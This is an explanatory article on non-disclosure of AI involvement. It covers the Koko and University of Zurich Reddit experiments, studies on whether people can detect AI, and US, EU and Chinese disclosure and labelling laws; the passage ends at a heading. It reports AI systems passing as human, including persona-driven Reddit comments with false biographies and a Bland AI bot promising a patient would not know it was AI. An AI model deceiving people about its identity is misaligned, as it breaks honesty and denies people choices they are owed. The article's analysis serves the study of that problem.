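# Non-disclosure of AI involvement in content and conversations

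## What non-disclosure is and what harm it is said to do

In AI governance, non-disclosure means failing to tell people that AI made the content in front of them, or that they are talking to an AI system. IBM lists it in its AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks that gives companies a vocabulary for deciding what to check before deploying a system. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk Atlas*, trace the catalogue to a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board and describe how it sorts risks by where they arise, into input, inference, output and non-technical risks. IBM classes non-disclosure as an output risk and groups it under misuse, which places the fault with people who deploy a system without disclosing it. IBM also marks it as specific to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. That label is debatable, since a company could also pass off an older,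 scripted chatbot as a person.

IBM has rewritten its *Non-disclosure risk for AI*, an entry only a few sentences long. An earlier, undated version said that hiding AI authorship "reduces trust and is deceptive", and that intentional deception might lead to decreased human agency, fines, reputational harm and other legal consequences. The June 2025 version drops these claims. It says that users must be notified when they are interacting with an AI system, and that not disclosing AI authorship can result in a lack of transparency, which is close to a restatement. The older claims were bolder and easier to test, but incomplete, because a reader who never finds out has no reason to lose trust. The newer version relies on a view of what people are owed, which evidence about what they believe or do cannot settle.

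Non-disclosure takes two forms. In one, a person converses with an AI system without being told that it is one, and the remedy is a notice saying so, called an identity disclosure. In the other, AI generates a text, image, video or recording without this being disclosed, and the usual remedy is a content label that people can see or hear. Legal duties to provide each remedy now exist. Many real cases fall between the two forms, including the one IBM chose as its example.

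### The Koko experiment

According to IBM, an online emotional support service used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, to write or augment responses to around 4,000 users without informing them, and its co-founder responded to the backlash by calling the study "exempt" from informed consent law. The service was Koko, a nonprofit that connects people who want support with volunteers. Edwards explained in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that on the chat platform Discord, a bot asked the person some multiple-choice questions, then passed a few anonymous sentences about their trouble to another user, who sent back a short anonymous message. During the test, which covered about 30,000 messages, the volunteer could use a reply from GPT-3 instead of writing one. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, the volunteer decided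 whether to edit, send or reject the draft.

Accounts differ on what the recipients knew. Rob Morris, the co-founder, announced the test on Twitter, writing that people had rated the AI-composed messages significantly higher than purely human ones and that response times had halved. He added that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ..." Many readers took this as an admission that Koko had not told its users about the AI. Morris told Gizmodo that "people" had meant himself and his team, that Koko explained the bot when users signed up, and that the messages carried a note reading "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". New Scientist added the clarification to its story, *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023). In Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, Morris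 also calls the feature "opt-in", but this may refer only to the volunteers who chose to use the tool, not to the recipients. Edwards noticed that the introduction to Koko's Discord server promised "real people who truly get you".

Edwards reports that Morris justified the exemption by saying he did not plan to publish the results. No institutional review board (a body that vets research on human subjects) had approved the test, though Gizmodo pointed out that a private company working outside a formal medical setting did not need that approval. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, thought this was the wrong standard for people in a vulnerable state. He told Gizmodo that anyone stepping outside the accepted standard of care should "overly disclose". The reports rely on Morris's word, but if his account is right, Koko's failing was to give users a weak notice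 along with a misleading promise, whereas IBM's summary makes it sound as if Koko gave no notice at all.

### The Reddit experiment

In an experiment on Reddit, researchers at the University of Zurich deliberately concealed their use of AI. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum of almost four million users where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that shift their view, so there is a record of which replies were persuasive.

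*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned summary, describes the procedure. They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the generic treatment, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised treatment, a separate model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. In the community-styled treatment, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 for analysis. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-styled ones 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human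 comments. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole run.

Those rates are striking, but the comparison is rough because it sets the best of 16 drafts against whatever ordinary users happened to type. Some of the accounts also used false biographies. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A false biography may well persuade people whether a human or an AI writes it. Because no group of users knew that the comments came from AI, the experiment cannot show whether an identity disclosure would have made them less persuasive. Such a disclosure would also not have told users that the accounts were meant to change their minds. That would require an intent disclosure, which states what the operators have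 set an AI system up to achieve.

The researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments but said the work was too important not to do. The university at first issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. It later told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. 404 Media also printed the profiling prompt, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers eventually apologised again, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers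 used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data.

### Whether people can tell unaided

According to the researchers, users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The University of Melbourne's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* reports that Reddit did better and removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though there is some confusion over the order of events. The harm of non-disclosure depends largely on how well people can recognise AI for themselves. If they generally could, non-disclosure would be a minor discourtesy.

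The best-known evidence comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. Interrogators exchanged messages with a human and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then picked the one they thought was human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, more often than they picked the actual person. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the character instructions, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa.

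*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reused 557 pairs of these conversations to compare human and automated judges. The human judges had been right in 54.6% of pairs overall, but in only about 40% where the AI had a persona. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right in 89%. Hager and colleagues caution that the human judges often asked questions designed to catch a machine. People in ordinary conversation don't, which suggests they would do worse.

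*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a systematic review of 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, also found that people's accuracy in detecting AI was mostly near chance, although six studies reported that people could detect it. In one of the 30, participants recognised an AI chat partner 85% of the time if the researchers had warned them that they might meet one, and 52% if not. The study had only 21 participants, so this is weak evidence that even a general warning helps.

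People's ability to recognize AI also depends on the kind of content. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants correctly identified the origin of AI-written text 58.6% of the time when it was fake content, but only 44.6% of the time when it was truthful. AI voices have so far been easier to recognize than text. None of the speech-to-speech systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026) passed as human, but that result is from February, and newer systems may already do so.

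The one substantial piece of counter-evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which annotators sorted 300 non-fiction articles into human and AI work. The combined vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. Some people evidently learn to detect AI writing without training. But hardly any readers pool their judgments this way, and the people best placed to learn the skill are those who already use these tools a lot.

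### How the harms are supposed to work

The most direct claimed harm is that people lose a choice. Hager and colleagues argue that to decide when and how to engage, people need to know whether the other party is human. Someone who wants to confide in a person, or would rather not argue with software, cannot act on that preference without knowing which they are talking to. This harm occurs as soon as the conversation starts, whatever happens in it.

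Misplaced trust comes from what people assume about a human speaker. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, warn in *Disclosure By Design* (2026) that users who do not know they are talking to AI may share sensitive information inappropriately or put unwarranted trust in its advice. Someone who mistakes an AI adviser for a nurse will assume training and some accountability, and may rely on the answer without checking it. This causes harm only if the advice is worse, or the conversation less private, than the person supposed.

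The argument about manipulation at scale is that AI reduces the effort it takes. One operator can run dozens of accounts, each with a suitable biography, and make a handful of people look like a crowd. The Reddit experiment shows that a small team could do something like this for four months. It also suggests a slower harm, the loss of trust. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members of the forum would still trust that they were not engaging with bots, and whether it could serve its purpose if they did not. Gausen and colleagues describe the same effect more generally, saying that people who can never be sure whether AI is involved fall back on suspicion, which is tiring.

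Impersonation and fraud depend on concealment. Gausen and colleagues cite romance scams, voice cloning for financial fraud and synthetic identity theft. These are probably the gravest harms on the list and the ones a duty to disclose addresses least directly, because fraudsters don't intend to comply. The case for disclosure here has to be indirect, for instance that when honest systems identify themselves, a system that doesn't is more suspicious.

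The remaining harm falls on people who used no AI. The same work is trusted less or rated lower once its author admits to using AI, and this disclosure penalty gives writers a motive to conceal it. When readers know that some writers do so, they can become suspicious of any text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research abstracts, the lack of a statement about AI use often made readers suspicious even of text written entirely by humans.

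Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for this outside the laboratory, in 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestselling books in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer alleged that AI had written the book, with checks by a second model and by hand. Thirty-eight reviews (4.4%) made the allegation. It was most common in reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 (35.1%) made it, all about three titles. Gardening came next at 5.7%, and every other category had at least one such review.

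Some of these accusations look sound. Reviewers of gardening books pointed to authors who did not seem to exist and photographs of the wrong plants. Others cannot be true. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concludes that "AI-generated" is becoming a general term of abuse for formulaic writing. The sample favours the harshest and most visible reviews, so the 4.4% figure does not estimate what readers in general think. It is also unclear how much the accusations harm authors. Dibia found no difference in sales rank between accused and unaccused books, but the books came from a bestseller list, which would have excluded any whose sales had collapsed because of suspicion.

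### The objection from good content

One objection is that accurate, useful content harms nobody, whoever wrote it. Koko's users, for example, rated the AI-assisted messages more highly. A reader commenting under Retraction Watch's report argued that the effect on Reddit came from the words and not their source, and that everyone there was pseudonymous anyway. Ramos more mildly asks whether being able to tell if AI was involved should matter at all. On this view, admissions staff should judge a personal statement by its verifiable facts and ignore the polish, which richer applicants could always buy.

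The objection is strong for a translation or a training plan, which a reader can check or try out, but much weaker for testimony. One of the Reddit accounts claimed to be a sexual assault survivor, which is true only if a survivor wrote it. When the speaker's experience is the evidence, nobody can judge whether the content is accurate without considering who wrote it.

A further reply, based on consent, would apply even if every word were accurate. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, objected to the Zurich study because it manipulated people "using deception, without consent". On this view, it is wrong to take a decision away from someone who would have wanted to make it, even if the outcome is good. Another Retraction Watch reader explained that being open to persuasion online depended on a sense of talking to a person. The argument does not rest on how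 disclosure affects behaviour, so an experiment in which disclosure changed nobody's mind would not refute it. It is hard to limit, however. Few people would want a notice about a spell-checker, and the principle of consent is not enough by itself to determine how much of a condolence letter a machine may draft before the recipient ought to know.

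## Rules that make chatbots and agents say they are AI

Lawmakers have taken two approaches to AI identity disclosure. California first banned a certain kind of deceit, and an operator can avoid liability by giving notice. The EU requires notice whatever the operator intends, and most of the newer American laws are closer to the EU's. Under a ban on deceit, a prosecutor has to prove intent, which is much harder than proving that a notice was missing.

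### California's ban on deceptive bots

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), in force since July 2019, states its ban in one sentence, and a person breaks the law only if every condition in that sentence is met.

The statute applies only to bots, which it defines as automated online accounts whose activity is entirely or almost entirely "not the result of a person". An account that a human runs with some help from software is not a bot. The bot must also communicate with someone in California on a public-facing website or application, which seems to exclude ordinary phone calls.

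The law applies only if the operator intends to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity. An operator who never thought about a notice does not have that intent. The operator must also aim to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication. This condition probably narrows the law most, because a bot that poses as a human deceives people about who is speaking, not necessarily about what it tells them. Read literally, the statute allows a bot to pose as a human as long as the rest of what it says is true. A court could treat the false identity as part of the content, but that would make the condition redundant.

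Finally, the law applies only if the purpose is to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction or to influence a vote in an election. It does not cover a bot that argues about immigration without aiming to influence a vote, or one that gives free medical advice.

An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under SB 1001 if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot communicates with. The statute therefore offers disclosure as a defence but does not strictly require it. The defence applies only to SB 1001, and the law firm Cooley points out that a business that discloses its bot may still be liable under California's Unfair Competition Law if its conduct is unlawful, fraudulent or unfair.

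The ban in California's SB 1001 applies to anything "online", including a small shop's website. Some summaries, such as the web guide *California Bot Disclosure Law (SB 1001)*, wrongly say that the duty applies only on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US users. The statute uses that figure only to define "online platform", a term that does not appear in the ban. The term matters only for a clause that relieves the service providers of such platforms, including web hosts, of any duty. The definition looks like a leftover from an earlier draft, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in *SB 1001* (2018). That draft would have made platforms take reports of undisclosed bots from users, respond to them quickly and report regularly to the Attorney General, but the final law has none of these duties.

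SB 1001 also sets no penalty and names no enforcer. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), another law firm, expected the Attorney General to rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and thought private plaintiffs might use that law to seek injunctions and restitution. The firm also warned that SB 1001's wording on intent would make cases harder to prove.

### Attempts to widen the ban

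A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these conditions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its analysis, *AB 410* (2025), that legislators in 2018 had worried mainly about commerce and elections, and that generative AI had since made it easy to impersonate people in many other settings. One of its examples was a customer service bot from Bland AI. When WIRED tested the bot on a mock call for a dermatology office, the bot promised that the patient would not know she was talking to an AI agent.

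The amended text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025) covered bots that run almost entirely on generative AI and that a reasonable person could mistake for humans. Anyone using such a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure it disclosed what it was on first contact, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead people about its identity. These duties would have applied even if the person using the bot was not trying to sell something, influence a vote or deceive anyone. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

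The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule for all bots, not just malicious ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. Some chatbots only deliver answers that people wrote in advance, and even the more sophisticated ones are coded by humans. The committee replied that the makers of generative AI do not decide what it will output, so the link to anyone's own expression is weak. It added that the bill would let a bot discuss anything as long as people knew it was a bot. The second reply is better because it has some force even if the output counts as somebody's speech. The committee admitted that a bot tuned closely enough to one person's message might raise free speech problems.

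LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025 and that a Senate committee held it on 29 August. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) still listed the 2018 ban as existing law.

The governor signed AB 1609, a narrower bill, on 28 September 2026, and it should take effect in January 2027. According to the text on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*AB 1609*, 2026), it applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The law does not require proof of intent. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for an initial violation and up to $10,000 for each later one. The businesses must also make a good faith effort to connect customers who ask for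 a human to one within 15 minutes, or to book an appointment. This makes the notice more useful, because customers who would rather deal with a person can act on it.

### The EU's duty to inform

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, whatever their motives, to design AI systems so that people know they are interacting with AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published two weeks before the start date, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

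The Commission sets four conditions for the disclosure duty to apply. The system must be an AI system, which excludes traditional out-of-office emails and rule-based quick replies. It must be intended to interact, meaning that information or actions pass both ways. A single prompt and reply is enough, but a spam filter does not qualify. The interaction must be direct, and it must be with natural persons, which excludes software that only exchanges data with other software.

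The condition that a person interact directly with the AI is the most open to argument. If a customer service representative uses AI to help write to a customer, the customer is not interacting directly with the AI. If a service mixes AI and human replies, it must disclose the AI replies unless humans have "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main participants in the conversation. The Commission adds that providers should not use the mere possibility of human review to get around the rule.

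The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and it must come at the latest when the interaction starts. A chatbot can open by stating that it is AI, or a voice system can announce it at the start of a call. The guidelines also list notices that do not suffice on their own:

- a disclosure only in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation
- a watermark or metadata that the user cannot perceive
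- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that services on a website use AI
- a technical description, such as a statement that the system uses LLMs

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission wants to avoid constant interruptions, partly because people stop noticing banners they see all the time. But it expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with children, health or financial advice, and AI companions to which users may become attached. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

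The guidelines require AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, to disclose on whose behalf they are acting as well as that they are artificial. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it must build the agent to say that it is artificial wherever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. Agents should also identify themselves to the person instructing them at key steps, such as when they ask for authorisation.

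The duty to name the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which only requires telling people that they are interacting with AI, so a provider might challenge it in court. But it is probably the most useful part of the guidelines. A tenant who knows that an agent is negotiating for the landlord can guess roughly what it is trying to achieve. The duty still requires less than an intent disclosure would, because the agent doesn't have to reveal its instructions.

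### Exceptions and fines

Providers need not give notice if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring that "almost no doubt [is] left" in the mind of an average member of the likely audience. The exception covers a code review chatbot available only to professional developers, but not a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform, because users may take its replies for a human's. The Commission also says that widespread awareness of chatbots does not make their use obvious, since people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one. This fits the Turing test results, in which interrogators who knew that one of their two partners was a machine often picked the wrong one.

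There is also an exception for AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as an AI undercover agent. Public bodies other than the police can also rely on this exception, subject to safeguards for third parties. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes burglary reports must still disclose that it is AI.

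The Act separately excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in spoken conversation. The Zurich team's system on Reddit could plausibly have qualified too if the rule had applied at the time. Research ethics and data protection law would still have applied.

A provider that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the rule, and anyone can lodge a complaint. Chatbots already on the market in August 2026 got no extra time to comply with Article 50(1), although older generative systems had until December to meet the separate rule on machine-readable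 marking.

### Companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems designed for an ongoing, human-like relationship. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) counted twelve states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026 in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine start in 2027. All twelve require a clear and conspicuous disclosure that the user is communicating with AI. Some states accept one notice at the outset, while others require repeated or persistent notices. Washington goes furthest by requiring providers to prevent their chatbots from telling any user that they are human, which several other states require only for minors.

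California's disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 2026. It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, as well as some video game characters and voice-activated speakers. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) say the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too, because a system can meet it without being marketed as a companion.

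Under SB 243, an operator must give notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. The EU's exception for obvious AI is similar, but it makes notice the default, so a provider must give notice unless it can show that the AI is obvious. In California, an adult who signs up to an app that advertises AI companions knows that the companions are AI, so the operator may owe that person no notice, however human the conversation becomes.

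The law gives stronger protection to users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are interacting with AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. SB 1001 does not itself give people a right to sue.

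On 10 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the state's rules for minors. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the general notice but deletes the three-hour reminder. Operators that allow children will instead have to give them a notice in suitable language and repeat it periodically during long interactions. They will also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. This restriction addresses a problem that an identity notice doesn't, since a child may know that a companion is AI and still believe that it loves them.

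According to Eichen and Leong, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California operators will apparently have no specific duty to remind children that a companion chatbot is AI.

### A sales chatbot with a human name

Suppose a furniture shop's website has a sales chatbot called Hannah, and nothing on the site indicates that it is AI. Under SB 1001, Hannah is a bot, it operates online and its purpose is to sell sofas. Sampson and Van Eecke, in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions*, note that people have generally understood the law's sales condition to cover any customer service bot.

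The other conditions are harder to meet. A human name is some evidence that the shop meant to mislead customers, but companies often give human names to software. A photograph of an employee would be better evidence. The prosecutor would also have to show that the shop meant to deceive customers about the content of the messages. If Hannah gives correct prices and delivery times, it is hard to see what that deception would be. The case is much stronger if the shop has set Hannah up to write that it has owned the same sofa for years. If Hannah's messages are accurate, using it without a notice is probably legal under SB 1001. From January, AB 1609 will close this gap for the largest retailers but not for a local shop.

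Article 50(1) is simpler to apply. Hannah meets all four conditions, and the exception for obvious AI is unlikely to apply to a shop that serves the general public. Customers must be told by the first message that Hannah is an AI. "Hannah, your assistant" would not be enough, but "Hannah, our AI assistant" probably would, as the guidelines do not forbid human names.

Responsibility for the AI notice depends on where the chatbot came from. A shop that has a chatbot built and runs it under its own name is the provider, so it must build in the notice. If the shop rents the chatbot from a software company that markets it under the company's own name, the company must build in the notice, and Article 50(1) places no duty on the shop as deployer (the business using the system). The guidelines do not make clear who would be at fault if the shop then switched the notice off, although EU consumer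 law on misleading practices might apply.

### The Koko case under both rules

SB 1001 would not apply even to Koko, the case IBM chose to illustrate non-disclosure. Koko was not selling anything to the people who asked for support or trying to influence their votes, which is enough to put it outside the law. It also seems not to meet the law's definition of a bot, since by Koko's account a volunteer decided whether to send each message.

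Had Article 50(1) been in force, whether it required telling the recipients about the AI would have depended on how the volunteers reviewed the drafts. The volunteers were using GPT-3 directly, so they needed to know that it was AI, and they did. The recipients heard only from the volunteers. If the volunteers had properly reviewed the drafts, the exemption would have applied and the recipients would have been owed no notice under this article. The guidelines do not specify how much reading counts as proper review of a private message. The faster response times could mean that the volunteers had less to type, or that some of them approved drafts after a glance. The published accounts do not show which.

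IBM's summary that the service used GPT-3 to "write or augment" responses covers situations that the EU would treat differently. If the system had written and sent messages by itself, Article 50(1) would have required a notice. Koko's wording, "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", might not have been clear enough, particularly for people in distress. But if a human properly reviewed and sent each message, IBM's example of non-disclosure would be lawful under both rules.

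AB 410 would not have changed this, because it covered only bots that communicate autonomously. The Assembly committee compared that limit to an earlier California law on AI-generated messages to patients, which waives the disclaimer if a licensed or certified health care provider has reviewed the message. The comparison does not fit Koko well, because a clinician who approves a message takes professional responsibility for it, and the patient mainly needs it to be correct. Koko's volunteers had no such role, and its users had been promised real people. Human review may have made the messages safer, but recipients still could not tell how much of the sympathy came from a person.

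## Rules for labelling AI-generated content, and how far they are followed

AI-generated content can spread beyond the person who prompted it, so a notice to that person does not inform people who see it later. The EU AI Act therefore gives providers and deployers separate duties. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generator to mark its output in a machine-readable way, with a watermark or metadata that software can detect but people normally cannot perceive. Article 50(4) requires the deployer to add a visible or audible label, but only to deepfakes and some published texts.

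### One video, from generator to viewer

Suppose the furniture shop with the chatbot called Hannah also wants a video advertisement showing a delighted customer sitting on one of its sofas. It hires an agency, which makes the whole clip, including the customer, with a commercial video generator and posts it on Instagram.

The provider, which is the company behind the generator, must mark the clip as AI-made and make a means of detecting the mark available, since the European Commission considers that marking alone does not comply. Providers can combine several techniques. According to Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Google has a watermark called SynthID and has committed to C2PA, an industry standard for metadata about a file's origin. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is harder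 to remove because it is part of the image or sound itself.

The agency is the deployer because it decides how to use the generator. The shop is not a deployer if it only commissioned the advertisement and left the use of AI to the agency. The agency must tell viewers that AI made the clip no later than when they first see it. If viewers are likely to miss the beginning, a notice shown only then is not enough.

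Instagram only carries the clip, so it has neither duty. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The separate Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says it is unclear who is liable if someone strips the marking from a deepfake and spreads it, and how the parties would share the liability.

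The agency cannot rely on the provider's marking instead of adding a label. A viewer would have to suspect the clip, find a detector and run the file through it to learn anything from the marking. The guidelines reflect this, since they treat "first exposure" to marked content as the moment when a person wants to verify it and opens the detection tool. Marking therefore helps people who are already suspicious, but the Zurich researchers reported that nobody on Reddit was suspicious. Marking is more useful to platforms, which can check uploads automatically and add labels themselves.

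### What counts as a deepfake

The agency owes viewers a label only if the clip is a deepfake. The Commission derives four tests from the Act's definition, and the clip must meet all of them:

- It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
- The subject exists.
- The subject is a person, object, place, entity (such as an animal) or event.
- The clip would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person.

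The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, which covers an invented delighted customer but leaves out dragons and elephants driving cars. This reading suits the purpose of the rule, since an invented customer can mislead buyers as well as a copy of a real one can. But it stretches the word a long way, and an advertiser facing a fine might ask a court to read it more literally.

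Whether the clip falsely appears authentic depends partly on its audience, but not on the agency's intentions. If children or elderly people are likely to see the clip, it may be enough that it would fool them. This is stricter than the exception for obvious chatbots, which depends on what is obvious to an average member of the audience. Minor edits do not create a deepfake, so an advertiser may show a real car against an AI-generated background if the car looks as it does in life. But if the agency used AI to make the sofa look better than the real one, the clip could be a deepfake even with no customer in it.

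Deployers must still disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The Commission's examples of works covered by this lighter rule include a film with a de-aged actor, and a manipulated image that clearly mocks a politician's decisions. The ordinary rule applies if the audience might be unsure what it is looking at, or if the work is both creative and informative. The agency might call its clip creative, but the guidelines exclude a very similar case from the lighter rule, a video in which a realistic synthetic influencer only shows off a sponsored product.

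### Text and human review

Article 50(4) covers text only if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. Even then, the deployer need not label the text if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. A grammar check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system does not count. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible. A newspaper can publish an AI-generated summary of an article without a label if an editor has properly checked it. Someone who self-publishes an AI-generated book about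 climate change without any competent review must label it.

An editor who checks facts and takes responsibility for mistakes probably protects readers from errors better than a label would. But as with Koko, readers still don't know from the review whether a person wrote the text.

### What may go unlabelled

The largest gap is personal use. The Act exempts individuals from deployers' duties when their activity is purely personal and non-professional, and the Commission says this includes people who share deepfakes on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. But a hobbyist who posts a fake video of a minister resigning apparently doesn't have to label it, however many people watch it. Other laws, such as defamation law, may still apply.

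Most advertising text is also exempt, unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Fantasy novels and private correspondence, including professional correspondence, are exempt too. Koko's messages would have been exempt as private correspondence, whether or not the volunteers had reviewed them.

The marking duty has fewer gaps because it applies to the provider, whoever uses the system. Providers must mark even a deepfake made for a family's Christmas card. They must also mark text summaries and replaced faces, but not source code or the results of standard editing, such as spellchecking, translation or red-eye removal.

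### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify what a mark or label should look like. Six independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 June 2026. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that following it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

Providers who sign the Code agree to mark content in more than one way, generally with digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique is good enough for most content. They must also offer a detection tool, usually for free. Slaughter and May note that forensic detection, which looks for signs of AI in files that have lost their marking, remains optional under the Code because it is not considered mature enough. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, signatories must also prohibit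 users from intentionally removing the metadata.

Deployers who sign the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content agree to put an icon or label where people will notice it under normal conditions. The icon or label should be embedded in the content itself unless the interface can display it on top (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Content with no visual element needs an audible disclaimer instead. The EU has designed an icon in three variants. The Commission calls it optional in its online introduction, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but signatories that don't use it need an equivalent.

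Signing the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, but it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. Authorities' checks on signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed as providers. xAI, Midjourney and TikTok were not on the list, though they may comply by other means. Meta and OpenAI had not signed the section for deployers, whose signatories are mostly small companies, advertising agencies and news sites.

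The grace period for older generators to comply with the marking duty ended on 2 December 2026, so a lack of marking on content produced that autumn is not necessarily a violation. Deployers had no grace period for labels. They need not label deepfakes made before 2 August 2026, but they must label AI-generated text covered by the rule if they publish it on or after that date, even if they generated it earlier.

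### Content laws in the United States and China

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is closer to the EU's marking duty than to its labelling duty. It requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one and supply a free detection tool. It does not cover text. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start from January to 2 August 2026. It also gave large platforms duties from 2027, including not knowingly stripping provenance data, which the Commission only encourages under Article 50.

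New York's law, in force since June 2026, requires a conspicuous notice in advertisements that feature a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-made human figure who is not recognisable as any real performer. The sofa customer fits that description, so the agency could not avoid New York's rule by arguing that she doesn't exist. The law is otherwise much narrower than the EU's, since it covers only advertisements.

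China requires more than either state. Since September 2025, its rules have required both a visible label and metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI disclosure label*.

### Labels on ordinary photographs

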